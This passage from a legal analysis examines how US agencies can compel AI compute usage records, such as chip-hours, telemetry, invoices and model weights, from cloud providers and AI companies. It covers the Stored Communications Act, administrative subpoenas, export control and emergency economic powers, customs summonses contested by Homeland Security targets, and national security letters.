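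The ban on volunteering records applies only to disclosures to a "governmental entity", a term whose definition doesn't include foreign governments. Read literally, the SCA lets an American provider give a foreign ministry usage records that it can't volunteer to the Commerce Department, although a contract or another law might forbid it. In 2018 Congress added an exception for records that certain foreign governments order a provider to produce. That exception would be unnecessary if providers could already disclose records to any foreign government, so a cautious provider might not rely on the literal reading. The ban also doesn't stop providers from selling records to private buyers.

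### What the government can compel

Section 2703 divides customer data into basic subscriber records, contents, and everything else. Pell and Salgado explain that practitioners call the last group transactional data. Most compute usage records are transactional data.

The table sorts the records from the earlier example, in which a company rented 32,768 chips for 90 days from a covered provider.

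| Record | Category under section 2703 | What the government needs |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's name, address and account number | Basic subscriber record | Subpoena |
| Card or bank account number | Basic subscriber record | Subpoena |
| Date service began; network addresses assigned to the customer | Basic subscriber record | Subpoena |
| Times and lengths of logins | Basic subscriber record | Subpoena |
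| General type of service, such as "AI computing" | Basic subscriber record | Subpoena |
| Exact chip type | Unclear | Subpoena on a broad reading; otherwise a 2703(d) order or warrant |
| Running time of each server, and so chip-hours | Unclear, but probably other records | Subpoena on a broad reading; otherwise a 2703(d) order or warrant |
| Number of chips, region, price and total charges | Other records | 2703(d) order or warrant |
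| Usage telemetry | Other records | 2703(d) order or warrant |
| Names the customer gave to folders or jobs | Unclear; possibly contents | 2703(d) order at least; a warrant is safer |
| Code, training data, model weights, prompts and outputs | Contents | Warrant in practice |

Records obtained by subpoena can help investigators qualify for a 2703(d) order. Suppose they suspect that a foreign company under US sanctions is renting the chips through a shell company. The payment details might lead to the foreign company's bank, and the network addresses might match its offices. A judge looks for specific facts like these before issuing the order.

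Orders for detailed telemetry could run into a practical problem. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier used nine counters, read once a second. For the example, that would come to:

32,768 chips × 7,776,000 seconds × 9 counters = about 2.3 trillion readings

The provider could ask the judge to narrow the order because it requests an unusually large volume of records. Section 2706 requires the government to pay the provider's reasonable costs of finding and assembling the records, including costs from any disruption to its normal operations. Investigators would therefore have good reason to ask for hourly averages instead.

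### Could a subpoena reveal chip type and chip-hours?

The U.S. Code includes "types of service utilized" and "records of session times and durations" among the records that an agency can get by subpoena. If each rented model of server is a type of service, and each server's running time is a session, then the subpoena reveals about as much as the invoice. The customer in the example rented 4,096 servers with eight chips each:

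4,096 servers × 90 days × 24 hours = about 8.85 million server-hours

8.85 million server-hours × 8 chips = about 70.8 million chip-hours

This is the same total as on the invoice, and an investigator could use it to estimate the size of the training run without going to a judge.

The government has a reasonable argument for this reading. A rented server starts and stops at recorded times, much as a phone call does. The same list includes telephone connection records, so an investigator with a subpoena can learn how much someone used a telephone, and arguably should be able to learn the same about a cloud account.

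But a session more naturally means the time a person or device is connected to a service. An engineer might log in for ten minutes to start a job that runs for three months. And "types" refers to kinds of service, not amounts. Before 2001, Congress already allowed subpoenas for the types of services a customer used, when the rest of the list was mostly about telephone accounts. The broad reading would also leave little for the stricter rule to protect, because almost every line in a cloud provider's logs has a start and an end.

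The narrow reading therefore seems better for chip-hours. The answer is less clear for chip type, because if the provider sells "eight-chip H100 servers" as a separate product, the name of the service the customer used includes the name of the chip.

An agency may also be able to estimate the amount of computing from the customer's payments. Once the provider discloses the customer's bank account number, the agency can ask the bank how much the customer paid. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, payments of about $142 million imply roughly 70.8 million chip-hours. This estimate would be cruder than one based on the invoice, since large customers negotiate discounts and the payments may also cover storage and other services.

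### Contents and hosted AI models

The SCA's text requires a warrant for the contents of communications only when they have been in an electronic communication service's electronic storage for 180 days or less. For older communications, and for contents held by a remote computing service, the government can use a subpoena or a 2703(d) order if it notifies the customer first, though it can often delay that notice. On this reading, an agency could subpoena a cloud provider for a developer's training data.

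In practice, investigators get warrants, largely because of *Warshak*. Some providers also require them. Pfefferkorn reports in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI discloses user content to law enforcement only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, has a vaguer policy that mentions subpoenas and court orders as well as warrants.

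Although the Stored Communications Act was passed in 1986, its description of protected contents fits AI training well. It covers communications that a remote computing service receives electronically from a customer, and material created "by means of computer processing" of those communications. Training data that a customer uploads fits the first category, and model weights fit the second because the provider's machines compute them from that data.

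Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and outputs are contents even though the user is communicating with a machine. Courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications for more than 20 years, and they have also treated search queries and information typed into web forms as contents. She concludes that AI companies are electronic communication services, remote computing services or both.

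Federal investigators seem to agree. A Homeland Security agent in Maine cited the SCA's warrant provisions in applying for a warrant for one ChatGPT user's data from OpenAI, and the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI. These cases are fairly weak evidence of government policy. Pfefferkorn acknowledges that the agent may have copied standard language from an email warrant, and the xAI warrant is sealed, so the public doesn't know which law it cited. *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, the law firm Perkins Coie's account of a 2026 privacy conference, reports that panelists reached much the same conclusion as Pfefferkorn but warned that the SCA's outdated definitions could lead a court to disagree.

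The better view is that a provider's account of what it supplied to a cloud customer is a record, even if the customer's message first prompted it. A customer might argue that if text typed into a web form is contents, so is a request for 4,096 servers, and that the resulting usage records should be treated the same way. But customers also type their names and card numbers into web forms, and Congress expressly made those details available by subpoena.

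The SCA's protection could also depend on how the provider may use the data. The SCA protects contents held by a remote computing service only if the service holds them solely to provide storage or processing and isn't authorized to access them to provide other services. In July 2024, the California Court of Appeal relied on this kind of limit in a case where a murder defendant sought the victim's messages from Snap and Meta. It held that the companies fell outside the SCA because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes.

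Pell and Salgado strongly criticized the decision, arguing that analyzing data to improve security or select advertisements is processing. They pointed out that almost everything a business does is partly for profit. The California Supreme Court agreed in September 2024 to review the case, according to *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*, a case summary by the law firm GMSR.

The ruling threatens chatbot users more than companies that rent chips. An AI company may want to train on its users' conversations, but providers that rent out chips typically don't inspect their customers' data. The "solely" condition also doesn't appear in the provisions that protect records, so a provider that uses telemetry to plan its next data center should still need an order before giving that telemetry to the government.

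### The limit on civil regulators

A regulator that doesn't suspect a crime may still want to know how many chips an AI company has rented, for example to check compliance with a licensing rule that carries only civil fines. Section 2703 allows the government to require records from a covered provider "only when" it uses one of the listed methods, and most of them are unavailable to this regulator. It can't get a warrant or a 2703(d) order, because both are tools for criminal investigations. It can use an administrative subpoena if a statute gives it that power, but the subpoena covers only basic subscriber records.

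The statute's history supports this reading. Until 1994, an agency could use an administrative subpoena to get any customer record other than contents, and a court order required only that the records be relevant to "a legitimate law enforcement inquiry." That year, Congress removed the subpoena option for most records and limited court orders to criminal investigations. In 1998 it added a narrow exception that lets law enforcement investigating telemarketing fraud get a telemarketer's name, address and place of business with a written request. Congress would hardly have needed this exception if civil investigators could already demand any records they considered relevant.

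The strongest textual objection is that the limit produces an absurd result. Congress didn't make the same change to the rules for contents, so the text still lets a civil agency subpoena a customer's stored code from a remote computing service, with notice, but not the number of chips that ran the code. A regulator could argue that Congress can't have meant to protect billing records more strongly than contents. But the wording of both provisions is clear, and courts don't usually rewrite a statute because part of it is outdated. *Warshak* has since removed much of the absurdity, and no Fourth Amendment ruling excuses an agency from following the SCA.

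The regulator has several ways around the limit. It can demand the records from the customer, because the SCA restricts what the government can get from providers, not from customers. It can also ask the customer to consent to the provider disclosing them. If the customer needs a license, the regulator might make consent a condition, though the customer could argue that consent given under that pressure isn't valid. Some regulatory violations, including export control violations, are also crimes if a company commits them willfully. A prosecutor with specific facts about such a violation could open a criminal investigation and seek an order, although a regulator who opened one merely to get the records would invite a challenge.

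These alternatives work poorly when the regulator doesn't know who the customers are. It might therefore subpoena a provider for the names of everyone who rented more than 10,000 chips in the past year. The provider would have a good argument for refusing. Names are basic subscriber records, which a subpoena can reach, but the regulator would also learn that each customer on the list had rented more than 10,000 chips, and the number of chips is not among the records a subpoena can reach. The regulator could instead ask for the names of all the provider's customers, but for a large provider that would be an enormous request, and most of the names would be useless.

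A rule requiring every provider to report its largest customers would face a similar conflict with the SCA unless Congress authorized it clearly.

### Notice, gag orders and preservation

The government needn't tell customers that it has obtained their records, but the provider may tell them unless a court issues a gag order. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b), an agency can request a gag order to accompany a subpoena, a 2703(d) order or a warrant. The judge must grant the request if there is reason to believe that notice would endanger someone, cause a suspect to flee, lead to evidence tampering or witness intimidation, or otherwise seriously jeopardize an investigation or unduly delay a trial. The judge decides how long the gag order lasts, and the statute sets no maximum.

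The last of these grounds is broad and doesn't mention criminal investigations. A civil regulator with an administrative subpoena could therefore argue that notice would jeopardize its inquiry. The regulator would still have to persuade a judge, even though it didn't need one to issue the subpoena.

Customers also have fewer formal rights to object when the government seeks usage records than when it seeks contents. An agency that uses a subpoena or a 2703(d) order to get contents can require the provider to make a backup copy, and the customer then has 14 days after receiving notice to ask a court to block the demand. The SCA has no equivalent procedure for usage records.

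Investigators can stop a provider from deleting data before they have any legal basis to obtain it. Under section 2703(f), a provider must preserve the records it has for 90 days when a governmental entity asks, and for another 90 if the agency renews its request. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval or any particular level of suspicion. This could be important for telemetry, because a provider may have no commercial reason to keep second-by-second readings for long. However, the provision covers records that already exist when the request is made. A request on day 30 of a 90-day training run would preserve the first month's readings but wouldn't clearly require the provider to keep later ones, so investigators would have to ask again.

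### Records held in other countries

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law that amended the SCA, requires providers to comply with a valid demand for records within their possession, custody or control, even if they store those records abroad. If the example's chips were in Norway and an American provider kept the usage logs there too, investigators could demand the logs from the provider in the United States. They would need the same subpoena, order or warrant as for logs in Virginia.

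Producing the records might violate another country's law. The CLOUD Act gives providers a procedure for objecting on that ground, but only when the government seeks the contents of communications. Even then, the provider must reasonably believe that the customer is neither a US person nor a US resident, and that disclosure would risk violating the law of a country that has a qualifying agreement with the United States. Before such an agreement can take effect, the Attorney General must certify that the country's laws provide what the U.S. Code calls "robust substantive and procedural protections for privacy and civil liberties." The provider normally has 14 days to file its objection.

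A provider that receives a demand for usage records can't use this procedure and would have to rely on comity, the older practice by which judges consider foreign governments' interests before enforcing a demand that conflicts with their laws. Congress expressly preserved comity for cases the new procedure doesn't cover. If a foreign customer has chips in its own country, its provider may therefore have a clearer way to object to a demand for the customer's model weights than to one for the customer's bills.

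### What happens when the government breaks the rules

If investigators use a subpoena to get a customer's telemetry when the SCA requires a court order, a defendant can't have the evidence excluded at trial for that reason alone. Section 2708 limits the remedies for nonconstitutional violations to those in the statute, which don't include excluding evidence. The defendant would also have to show a Fourth Amendment violation.

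That gap is especially serious for compute usage records. If investigators take emails without a warrant, the defendant can rely on *Warshak*. If they unlawfully obtain an invoice, or perhaps telemetry, the SCA may be the only law they broke. Pell and Salgado's 2026 proposal would allow courts to exclude evidence for some violations of the SCA.

Section 2707 of the SCA lets a customer sue a provider, or anyone else other than the United States, for a knowing or intentional violation. The customer can recover its actual losses plus any profits the violator made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was willful. Section 2712 allows suits against the United States for willful violations, with a minimum of $10,000. These minimums would mean little to a company that had spent over $140 million on chips. Such a company could seek more,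 but it might struggle to prove that it lost money because an official saw its usage records.

The threat of a lawsuit may have more effect on the provider. The SCA protects a provider that complies with a valid demand, and good-faith reliance on a court order or grand jury subpoena is a complete defense. A provider that gives an agency telemetry in response to an administrative subpoena is less certain to be protected. It would argue that it had obeyed a subpoena, or that the statute behind the subpoena authorized the disclosure. The customer would reply that section 2703 plainly doesn't allow an agency to get telemetry that way. A provider can avoid that dispute by producing only the basic subscriber records and telling the agency to get an order for the rest.

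## What can an agency obtain with a subpoena no judge has approved?

An agency with the necessary statutory authority can use an administrative subpoena to get almost any relevant business record from an AI company, including detailed logs of its training runs. If the agency subpoenas the company's cloud provider instead, the Stored Communications Act (SCA) limits it to basic subscriber records. The recipient of either subpoena can usually refuse without penalty until a court orders it to comply. In 2025 and 2026, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) withdrew several demands to technology companies after the people affected went to court.

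### From issue to enforcement

Agencies have no general power to demand records, so they can issue an administrative subpoena only when a statute authorizes it. The statute determines what the agency may investigate and may also restrict which officials can issue a subpoena and which records they can demand. An official serves the company with a subpoena that describes the records and sets a deadline.

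A company that objects to a subpoena usually negotiates with the agency first, and courts expect it to. It might ask for more time or offer monthly totals instead of second-by-second readings. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), two salt producers refused to file reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered, but they never asked the FTC to narrow or clarify its order. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore declined to consider whether the reports would be too burdensome.

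If the company still refuses, the agency normally has to ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. The U.S. Supreme Court noted in 1946 that Congress had not yet let officials enforce their own subpoenas, and modern statutes generally don't either. The judge hears both sides and can enforce, narrow or reject the demand. A company that loses and still refuses to comply risks punishment for contempt of court.

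### The test for enforcement

The modern test comes from *Oklahoma Press Publishing Co. v. Walling* (1946), in which the Labor Department had subpoenaed two newspaper publishers' records of wages and hours, and of the news and advertising they sent or received across state lines. The department wanted to know whether federal wage law covered the publishers and, if so, whether they had broken it. The publishers argued that the subpoenas were unreasonable searches.

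The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the department. An agency doesn't need a pending charge or the kind of evidence that a warrant requires. Congress must have authorized the investigation for a purpose that Congress may pursue, and the subpoena must seek relevant records, describe them adequately, and ask for no more than the inquiry needs. Courts usually quote the shorter version in *Morton Salt*: the inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant. An agency that meets this test may investigate a corporation merely out of "official curiosity" about whether it is obeying the law.

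In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) wanted to re-examine a company's records for years in which it could collect more tax only by proving fraud. The Supreme Court held that the IRS didn't need probable cause to suspect fraud. The IRS had to show that it had a legitimate purpose, that the records might be relevant to that purpose, that it didn't already have the information, and that it had followed the steps in the tax code. A judge could still refuse to enforce a summons that the IRS had issued to harass someone or pressure them in another dispute. Lower courts have applied similar tests to other agencies.

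Under these cases, an AI company would struggle to defeat a reasonably specific subpoena. It couldn't refuse on the ground that its records were incriminating, because corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination. It also couldn't win simply by arguing that the agency's rules don't apply to it, since the publishers in *Oklahoma Press* made much the same argument and lost. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) subpoenaed a company to find out whether its chips had gone abroad, the company couldn't demand that BIS first prove an export.

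Breadth and cost are more promising objections, though courts have allowed some very broad demands. *Oklahoma Press* cites an earlier case in which the Court enforced a subpoena for all of a corporation's letters, telegrams and account books over 15 months. It contrasts this with *FTC v. American Tobacco Co.* (1924), where the Court refused to let the FTC look through all of a company's papers in the hope of finding something. A court would probably enforce a demand for the job logs from one 90-day training run, but probably not a demand for every computing record since the company's founding. A company could also object to producing all 2.3 trillion telemetry readings in the earlier example.

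### Precompliance review

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what happens when officials demand records without a court hearing. A city ordinance required hotels to record who stayed with them, when, in which room, at what rate and how they paid. A cloud bill contains similar details. Hotels had to show the records to any police officer who asked, and an operator who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

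The Court struck down the inspection requirement by five votes to four. It held that a hotel must have an opportunity for precompliance review, in which a neutral decision-maker considers its objection before it can be penalized for refusing. The city could provide this opportunity by having the officer issue an administrative subpoena on the spot, as long as the hotel could ask an administrative judge to cancel it. The Court also rejected the city's argument that hotels were a closely regulated industry, in which the government can sometimes inspect without a warrant or precompliance review.

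Most administrative subpoenas already meet this standard, because the agency must go to court before it can force anyone to comply. *Patel* matters more when an agency can fine a company directly for refusing, because it gives the company a much stronger argument than the salt producers had in 1950. They warned that the government could delay suing while ruinous penalties accumulated. The Court replied that judges might not be powerless in that situation but left the question open.

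However, *Patel* protects the business that receives the demand. Hotel operators brought the case, and the Court considered their interest in their own records. A cloud provider could therefore claim precompliance review for itself, but the decision doesn't require anyone to tell the provider's customers about the demand.

### Export control powers

The U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, gives the Commerce Department two ways to demand records. The department may "require, inspect, and obtain" records and other information from anyone subject to the Act. It may also subpoena any person to produce books, records and other writings. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses both powers on the department's behalf. The Act provides for court enforcement only of subpoenas, and a judge can order compliance only after notice and a hearing.

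A separate rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 762*, sets out which records companies must keep available. It covers exports of goods, software and technology, their known onward movements, and other transactions under the export rules. A company that exports chips must keep its contracts, correspondence, notes, account books and financial records for these transactions, but not its sales summaries or records of individual customers' credit status.

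The company must keep these records for five years, counted from the latest relevant event. If a distributor ships chips to Malaysia in June 2026 and later learns that the buyer moved them to another country in January 2029, it must keep the records until January 2034. Once BIS or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the company can't destroy it without written permission, however old it is.

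Under Part 762, BIS first asks a company in the United States for the records, issues a subpoena if the company doesn't cooperate, and can then go to court. If BIS tried to fine a company for refusing the initial request, the company could invoke *Patel*. BIS might respond that exporting advanced chips is a closely regulated business, and it is unclear who would win. The rule is stricter for people abroad who must keep export records. They have to produce those records on request, and the rule doesn't mention a subpoena or a hearing.

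These powers clearly cover a chip seller's records of what it exported and to whom, but less clearly cover records of cloud usage. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS concluded that providing computing capacity isn't in itself an export. Part 762 extends to some services for foreign users involved in weapons proliferation, so a provider that knowingly supported such a customer might have to keep records of that work. An ordinary rental of chips in Virginia to an American company doesn't appear to create any duty to keep records. BIS could still subpoena any usage records that existed, but the company could lawfully have deleted them before BIS asked.

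When BIS subpoenas a cloud provider, the SCA's limits on civil regulators probably also apply. BIS could argue that the 2018 Act overrides the SCA because it was passed later and covers "any other information." But the 2018 Act doesn't mention the SCA, and courts rarely conclude that Congress repealed a specific privacy rule without saying so.

A company also has limited control over its records after BIS obtains them. The U.S. Code requires BIS to withhold them from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Within the government, officials must share relevant information with other agencies that enforce export controls and may share it with the remaining agencies case by case. The chair or senior minority member of a responsible congressional committee can also obtain it. These rules reasonably protect an AI company's records from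 competitors, but other agencies could use records from an export investigation to make decisions about AI.

The Act also exempts BIS's export control work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions. A company that objects to a BIS subpoena would therefore usually refuse to comply and raise its objections when BIS asked a court to enforce it.

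### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the President restrict transactions with foreign countries or their nationals after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. The Treasury Department uses the Act to administer most US sanctions. Under 50 U.S.C. 1702(a)(2), the President can require anyone to keep full records of transactions the Act covers, to report on them under oath, and to produce contracts, account books and other papers.

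This power goes further than an ordinary subpoena because it can compel a company to write a new report. The Treasury can also use it on anyone who holds the records, including the customer, the cloud provider or the customer's bank. But a declared emergency must cover the subject, and the demand must concern a transaction or property that the Act reaches, which generally means a foreign interest. A Chinese company's rental of American chips could qualify if an emergency order covered it. A rental by an American company with no foreign owners, suppliers or users would be unlikely to qualify.

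IEEPA's reporting power also conflicts with the SCA when the government demands records from a cloud provider. The government's argument for overriding the SCA is weaker under IEEPA than it is for BIS, because Congress passed the SCA nine years after IEEPA. The SCA's limits apply to any "governmental entity" and contain no general exception for economic emergencies, though the government could argue that Congress didn't intend a privacy statute to obstruct sanctions during an emergency.

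Refusing a Treasury demand could also be riskier than refusing a BIS subpoena, because the Treasury can impose civil fines for violating IEEPA without first asking a court to enforce the demand. A company that wanted to challenge an unreasonable demand might have to risk a fine, and *Patel* would support its claim to a hearing before taking that risk. But judges often defer to the government on foreign threats, and they might distinguish a sanctions inquiry from the police requests to see hotel registers in *Patel*.

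### Tax and customs summonses

The IRS needs a judge's approval before it can serve a John Doe summons, which demands records about people the agency can't name. Under 26 U.S.C. 7609(f), the IRS must show that it is investigating an identifiable group, that it has a reasonable basis to believe members of the group may have broken tax law, and that it can't readily get the information elsewhere. Since 2019 it has also had to tailor the request narrowly to the suspected violation.

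The judge hears only from the IRS at this stage. The IRS must generally notify a taxpayer named in an ordinary summons to a third party, and the taxpayer then has 20 days to ask a court to cancel it. A John Doe summons names no taxpayer, so there is nobody to notify. The company that receives it can still object, as Coinbase did in the dispute that led to *Harper*. The IRS first requested records on all of Coinbase's US customers over three years. It later limited the request mainly to customers with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, and in 2017 a judge enforced the summons for fewer kinds of records than the IRS had sought.

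A chip-hour threshold could work in a similar way, but the IRS would need a tax reason for it, such as a suspicion that people who rent many chips to mine cryptocurrency are hiding their income. It couldn't use the summons just to find out who is training large AI models. A cloud provider could also raise the same SCA objection to a summons based on usage as it could to other regulators' subpoenas.

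Customs summonses are narrower still. EFF describes section 1509 of the Tariff Act as a tool for determining what people owe on imported merchandise, although the section also covers fines, penalties and compliance with customs law generally. The ACLU of the District of Columbia's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) points out that the section also limits which records officials can demand. These must be records that the law requires importers and exporters to keep, or records that officials have probable cause to believe concern prohibited imports. The issuing official must also hold at least the rank of district director or special agent in charge.

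A company that imports AI servers from Taiwan would have to keep purchase and shipping papers, and customs officials could use a summons to find out how many servers it bought and what it paid. The summons would not normally let them obtain the company's records of how it used the servers.

### Records that need more than a subpoena

*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited what any of these powers can do when a third party holds someone's private records. Justice Alito argued in dissent that a subpoena never requires probable cause and that the lenient test for subpoenas applies however private the records are. He reasoned that the recipient of a subpoena finds the documents and hands them over, whereas officers conducting a search go through the files themselves.

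The U.S. Supreme Court majority disagreed, noting that the Court had never held that the government could subpoena a third party for records in which a suspect had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Almost all the cases Justice Alito cited concerned less private evidence or "a corporation's own books." The majority reasoned that if a subpoena were always enough, investigators could use one to collect private letters or the contents of a phone out of official curiosity. It still expected subpoenas to be enough in the "overwhelming majority" of investigations.

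Justice Alito made this argument again in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). He imagined a travel agency that kept a detailed record of a customer's road trips with the customer's permission. If a grand jury had subpoenaed the agency during at least the country's first century, he argued, the customer could not have objected on Fourth Amendment grounds. The U.S. Supreme Court majority answered in a footnote that *Carpenter* had already rejected the idea that an order to produce documents is never a search.

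A cloud customer probably has no reasonable expectation of privacy in billing records, so the Constitution wouldn't stop an agency from subpoenaing them. If a court decided that customers did have that expectation in detailed telemetry, investigators looking for evidence of a crime would generally need a warrant to get the telemetry from the provider.

A civil regulator might still argue that it didn't need a warrant. *Carpenter* and *Chatrie* involved searches for evidence of crime, while *Patel* accepted the use of subpoenas to inspect business records if the recipient could get precompliance review. The customer could reply that a hearing for the provider doesn't protect a customer who doesn't know about the demand. The Supreme Court hasn't resolved this question.

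Providers may not argue on their customers' behalf that the government needs a warrant. In *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), the law firm ZwillGen explains that *Chatrie* restricts the government and doesn't make providers liable under the Fourth Amendment. The firm expects that a provider that obeys an SCA order will still have legal immunity unless a court has already ruled that the government needs a warrant for that kind of data. A provider therefore takes little legal risk by handing over telemetry under a court order, at least until a court rules in another customer's case that telemetry requires a warrant.

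### The AI company or its provider

An agency that wants compute usage records often has a choice between asking the AI company and asking its cloud provider.

| | Subpoena to the AI company | Subpoena to its cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Records available | Any relevant records within the agency's powers, including invoices, telemetry and internal logs | Basic subscriber records |
| Who gets notice | The AI company, because it receives the subpoena | The provider; the customer finds out only if someone tells it |
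| Who can object | The AI company | The provider, and the customer if it finds out in time |
| Likely objections | Lack of authority, irrelevance, breadth, cost, trade secrets | The same, plus the SCA's limits and any privacy claim the customer has |

The AI company can't use the SCA to resist a subpoena for its own records. Storing its logs in the cloud doesn't protect them either, since the company still controls them and can download them. The agency can also obtain code and model weights if they are relevant. The company would probably ask a judge to limit who could see them, and it could argue that the agency doesn't need the model to find out how much computing was used.

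To get detailed records, an agency therefore has to go to the company with the strongest reason to contest the subpoena. It can keep its inquiry quiet by going to the provider instead, but it will get much less information.

Landlords and utilities are an exception because the SCA doesn't usually cover them. An agency with the necessary authority could subpoena a year of power readings for a building, and the AI company inside might never know unless its lease or electricity contract required the landlord or utility to tell it.

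### The Homeland Security disputes

According to EFF, DHS has used customs summonses since early 2025 to demand that Google, Meta, Reddit and Discord hand over identifying information about anonymous social media users. Many of the users had criticized immigration enforcement or posted about the movements of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents. A cloud provider might receive the same kind of demand, though none of these cases concerned computing.

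In February 2026, DHS issued a disputed summons for Google's records on a Canadian who had criticized President Trump online under a pseudonym. The summons covered five months and included location information and "all available activity, connection, and transactional logs." The same request for a cloud computing account would cover most of the customer's usage records.

Google told the man five days later and gave him 14 days to object. He did, and Google withheld the records but wouldn't promise to do so indefinitely. In May he sued DHS. The complaint by the ACLU of the District of Columbia alleges that he hadn't entered the United States since 2015 and had imported and exported nothing during the period in question, so DHS had no customs reason to investigate him. It also argues that the SCA doesn't let an agency get such logs with an administrative subpoena. An AI company could make both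 kinds of argument against a demand to its cloud provider.

Customers don't always get as much time. In September 2025, DHS sent Meta two summonses about accounts that warned people in Montgomery County, Pennsylvania, about ICE activity. The ACLU of Pennsylvania's *Doe v. DHS*, a case page by the lawyers for one account holder, confirms that DHS cited the customs statute. IBTimes UK's *DHS Sends Subpoenas to Google, Meta, Reddit, and Discord to Identify Americans* reports that Meta waited 22 days to tell the account holders. Meta then gave them ten days to prove they were challenging the demand in court. They did so, and a federal judge blocked Meta from handing over the information. DHS at first defended the summonses but dropped them in January 2026, according to Belanger (2026), in *Instagram ICE critic wins fight to stay anonymous as DHS backs down*.

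Other challenges ended similarly. Davis Vanguard's *DHS Drops Subpoena Targeting Anonymous Instagram Users in Free Speech Victory* (2025) describes a demand to Meta about people who had posted videos of immigration raids in Los Angeles. DHS said the posts exposed and harassed its agents, but it withdrew the subpoena after a court challenge. The Civil Liberties Defense Center's *DHS Withdraws Summons in Resounding Win for First Amendment Rights* (2026) reports that DHS withdrew a summons to Reddit in March 2026. The investigator had asked Reddit not to disclose the summons, but such a request doesn't bind a company unless a court order or statute requires nondisclosure.

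By withdrawing, DHS avoided rulings that could have limited its next demand. In 2017, it also withdrew a customs summons for the identity of a government critic after Twitter sued, so Twitter dropped its case a day after filing it (The Washington Times, 2017). The department's inspector general later found that customs officials had issued summonses improperly, but DHS has since used the power against critics again. EFF (2026) has sued for any internal policies or legal memos that DHS relies on when it uses section 1509 for purposes unrelated to customs debts.

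The withdrawn demands are the ones that somebody contested, often with free help from a civil liberties group, so they don't show that most demands fail. The Canadian's complaint cites a February 2026 *New York Times* report that the four technology companies had received hundreds of administrative subpoenas from DHS in recent months. Government officials confirmed that Google, Meta and Reddit had complied with some of them, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS uses administrative subpoenas to obtain personal data from critics*.

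An AI company would have more money for lawyers than most of these users, but it couldn't rely on their First Amendment right to criticize the government anonymously. Its best arguments would be that the agency had exceeded its statutory authority or ignored the SCA, and the company could make them only if it knew about the demand. A company renting thousands of chips has enough bargaining power to ask for a contract that requires the provider to notify it promptly of any demand, unless the law forbids notice, and to wait for a court's decision before handing anything over.

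## What changes when the demand is made for national security?

National security demands usually come with secrecy rules, which can prevent a provider from notifying a customer even when their contract promises notice. But these demands don't necessarily get the government more records. An FBI official can sign a national security letter without asking a judge, but can use it to get little more than a customer's name and address. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets the government obtain much more, including contents, but only for foreigners abroad. Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, though the government can keep using it until March 2027 under an existing court approval.

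FISA, passed in 1978, governs surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence. The government applies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which usually hears only the government's side and keeps its orders classified. The table shows what each power could get from the cloud provider in the earlier example.

| Power | Who approves | Whose records | What the provider would produce |
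|---|---|---|---|
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | A named customer, in a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Name, address and length of service, if the letter binds the provider at all |
| Section 702 directive | The court approves yearly rules; officials choose the targets | Non-Americans abroad | Contents, and probably usage records |
| Business-records order | A judge of the surveillance court | A foreign power or its agent | Nothing, unless the investigation dates from before March 2020 |
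| Individual FISA surveillance order | A judge of the surveillance court | A foreign power or its agent | Communications, including data sent to and from the rented chips |

### National security letters

A national security letter works much like an administrative subpoena. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* identifies five statutes that authorize these letters to communications providers, financial institutions and credit agencies. Section 2709 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Counterintelligence access to telephone toll and transactional records*, covers communications providers. The FBI Director can sign the letters or delegate signing to officials ranked no lower than Deputy Assistant Director at headquarters or Special Agent in Charge of a field office. The signer must certify that the records are relevant to an authorized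 investigation to protect against international terrorism or clandestine intelligence activities.

The FBI would meet that test if it suspected that a foreign spy agency was renting chips through a front company, but not if it just wanted to know who is training large models. The letter must also identify a specific person, entity, telephone number or account, so the FBI can't use it to ask for the names of everyone who rented more than 10,000 chips.

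The statute is inconsistent about what the FBI can demand. One subsection requires providers to hand over "electronic communication transactional records," which sounds broad enough to include usage logs. The next subsection, which sets out what the FBI may request, lists only name, address, length of service and toll billing records, meaning records of telephone calls. In 2008 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the FBI that the shorter list is complete, although it accepted that email and similar services have some equivalent of toll records. An invoice for chips is a billing record for computing rather than for calls or messages, so a letter about the example's customer would produce only the customer's name, address and length of service. A grand jury subpoena would produce more, including payment details and network addresses.

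A company that rents out only processing power may not have to answer a national security letter. Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and doesn't mention remote computing services. Section 2703, in the same chapter, covers both kinds of provider, so Congress knew how to include the second. In 2022 the surveillance court sided with an unidentified company in a section 702 dispute over the definition of an electronic communication service. According to unnamed sources in NCJA's *privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, the judges found that a data center service doesn't itself let its users send or receive messages. The same reasoning would excuse a company that only rents out chips.

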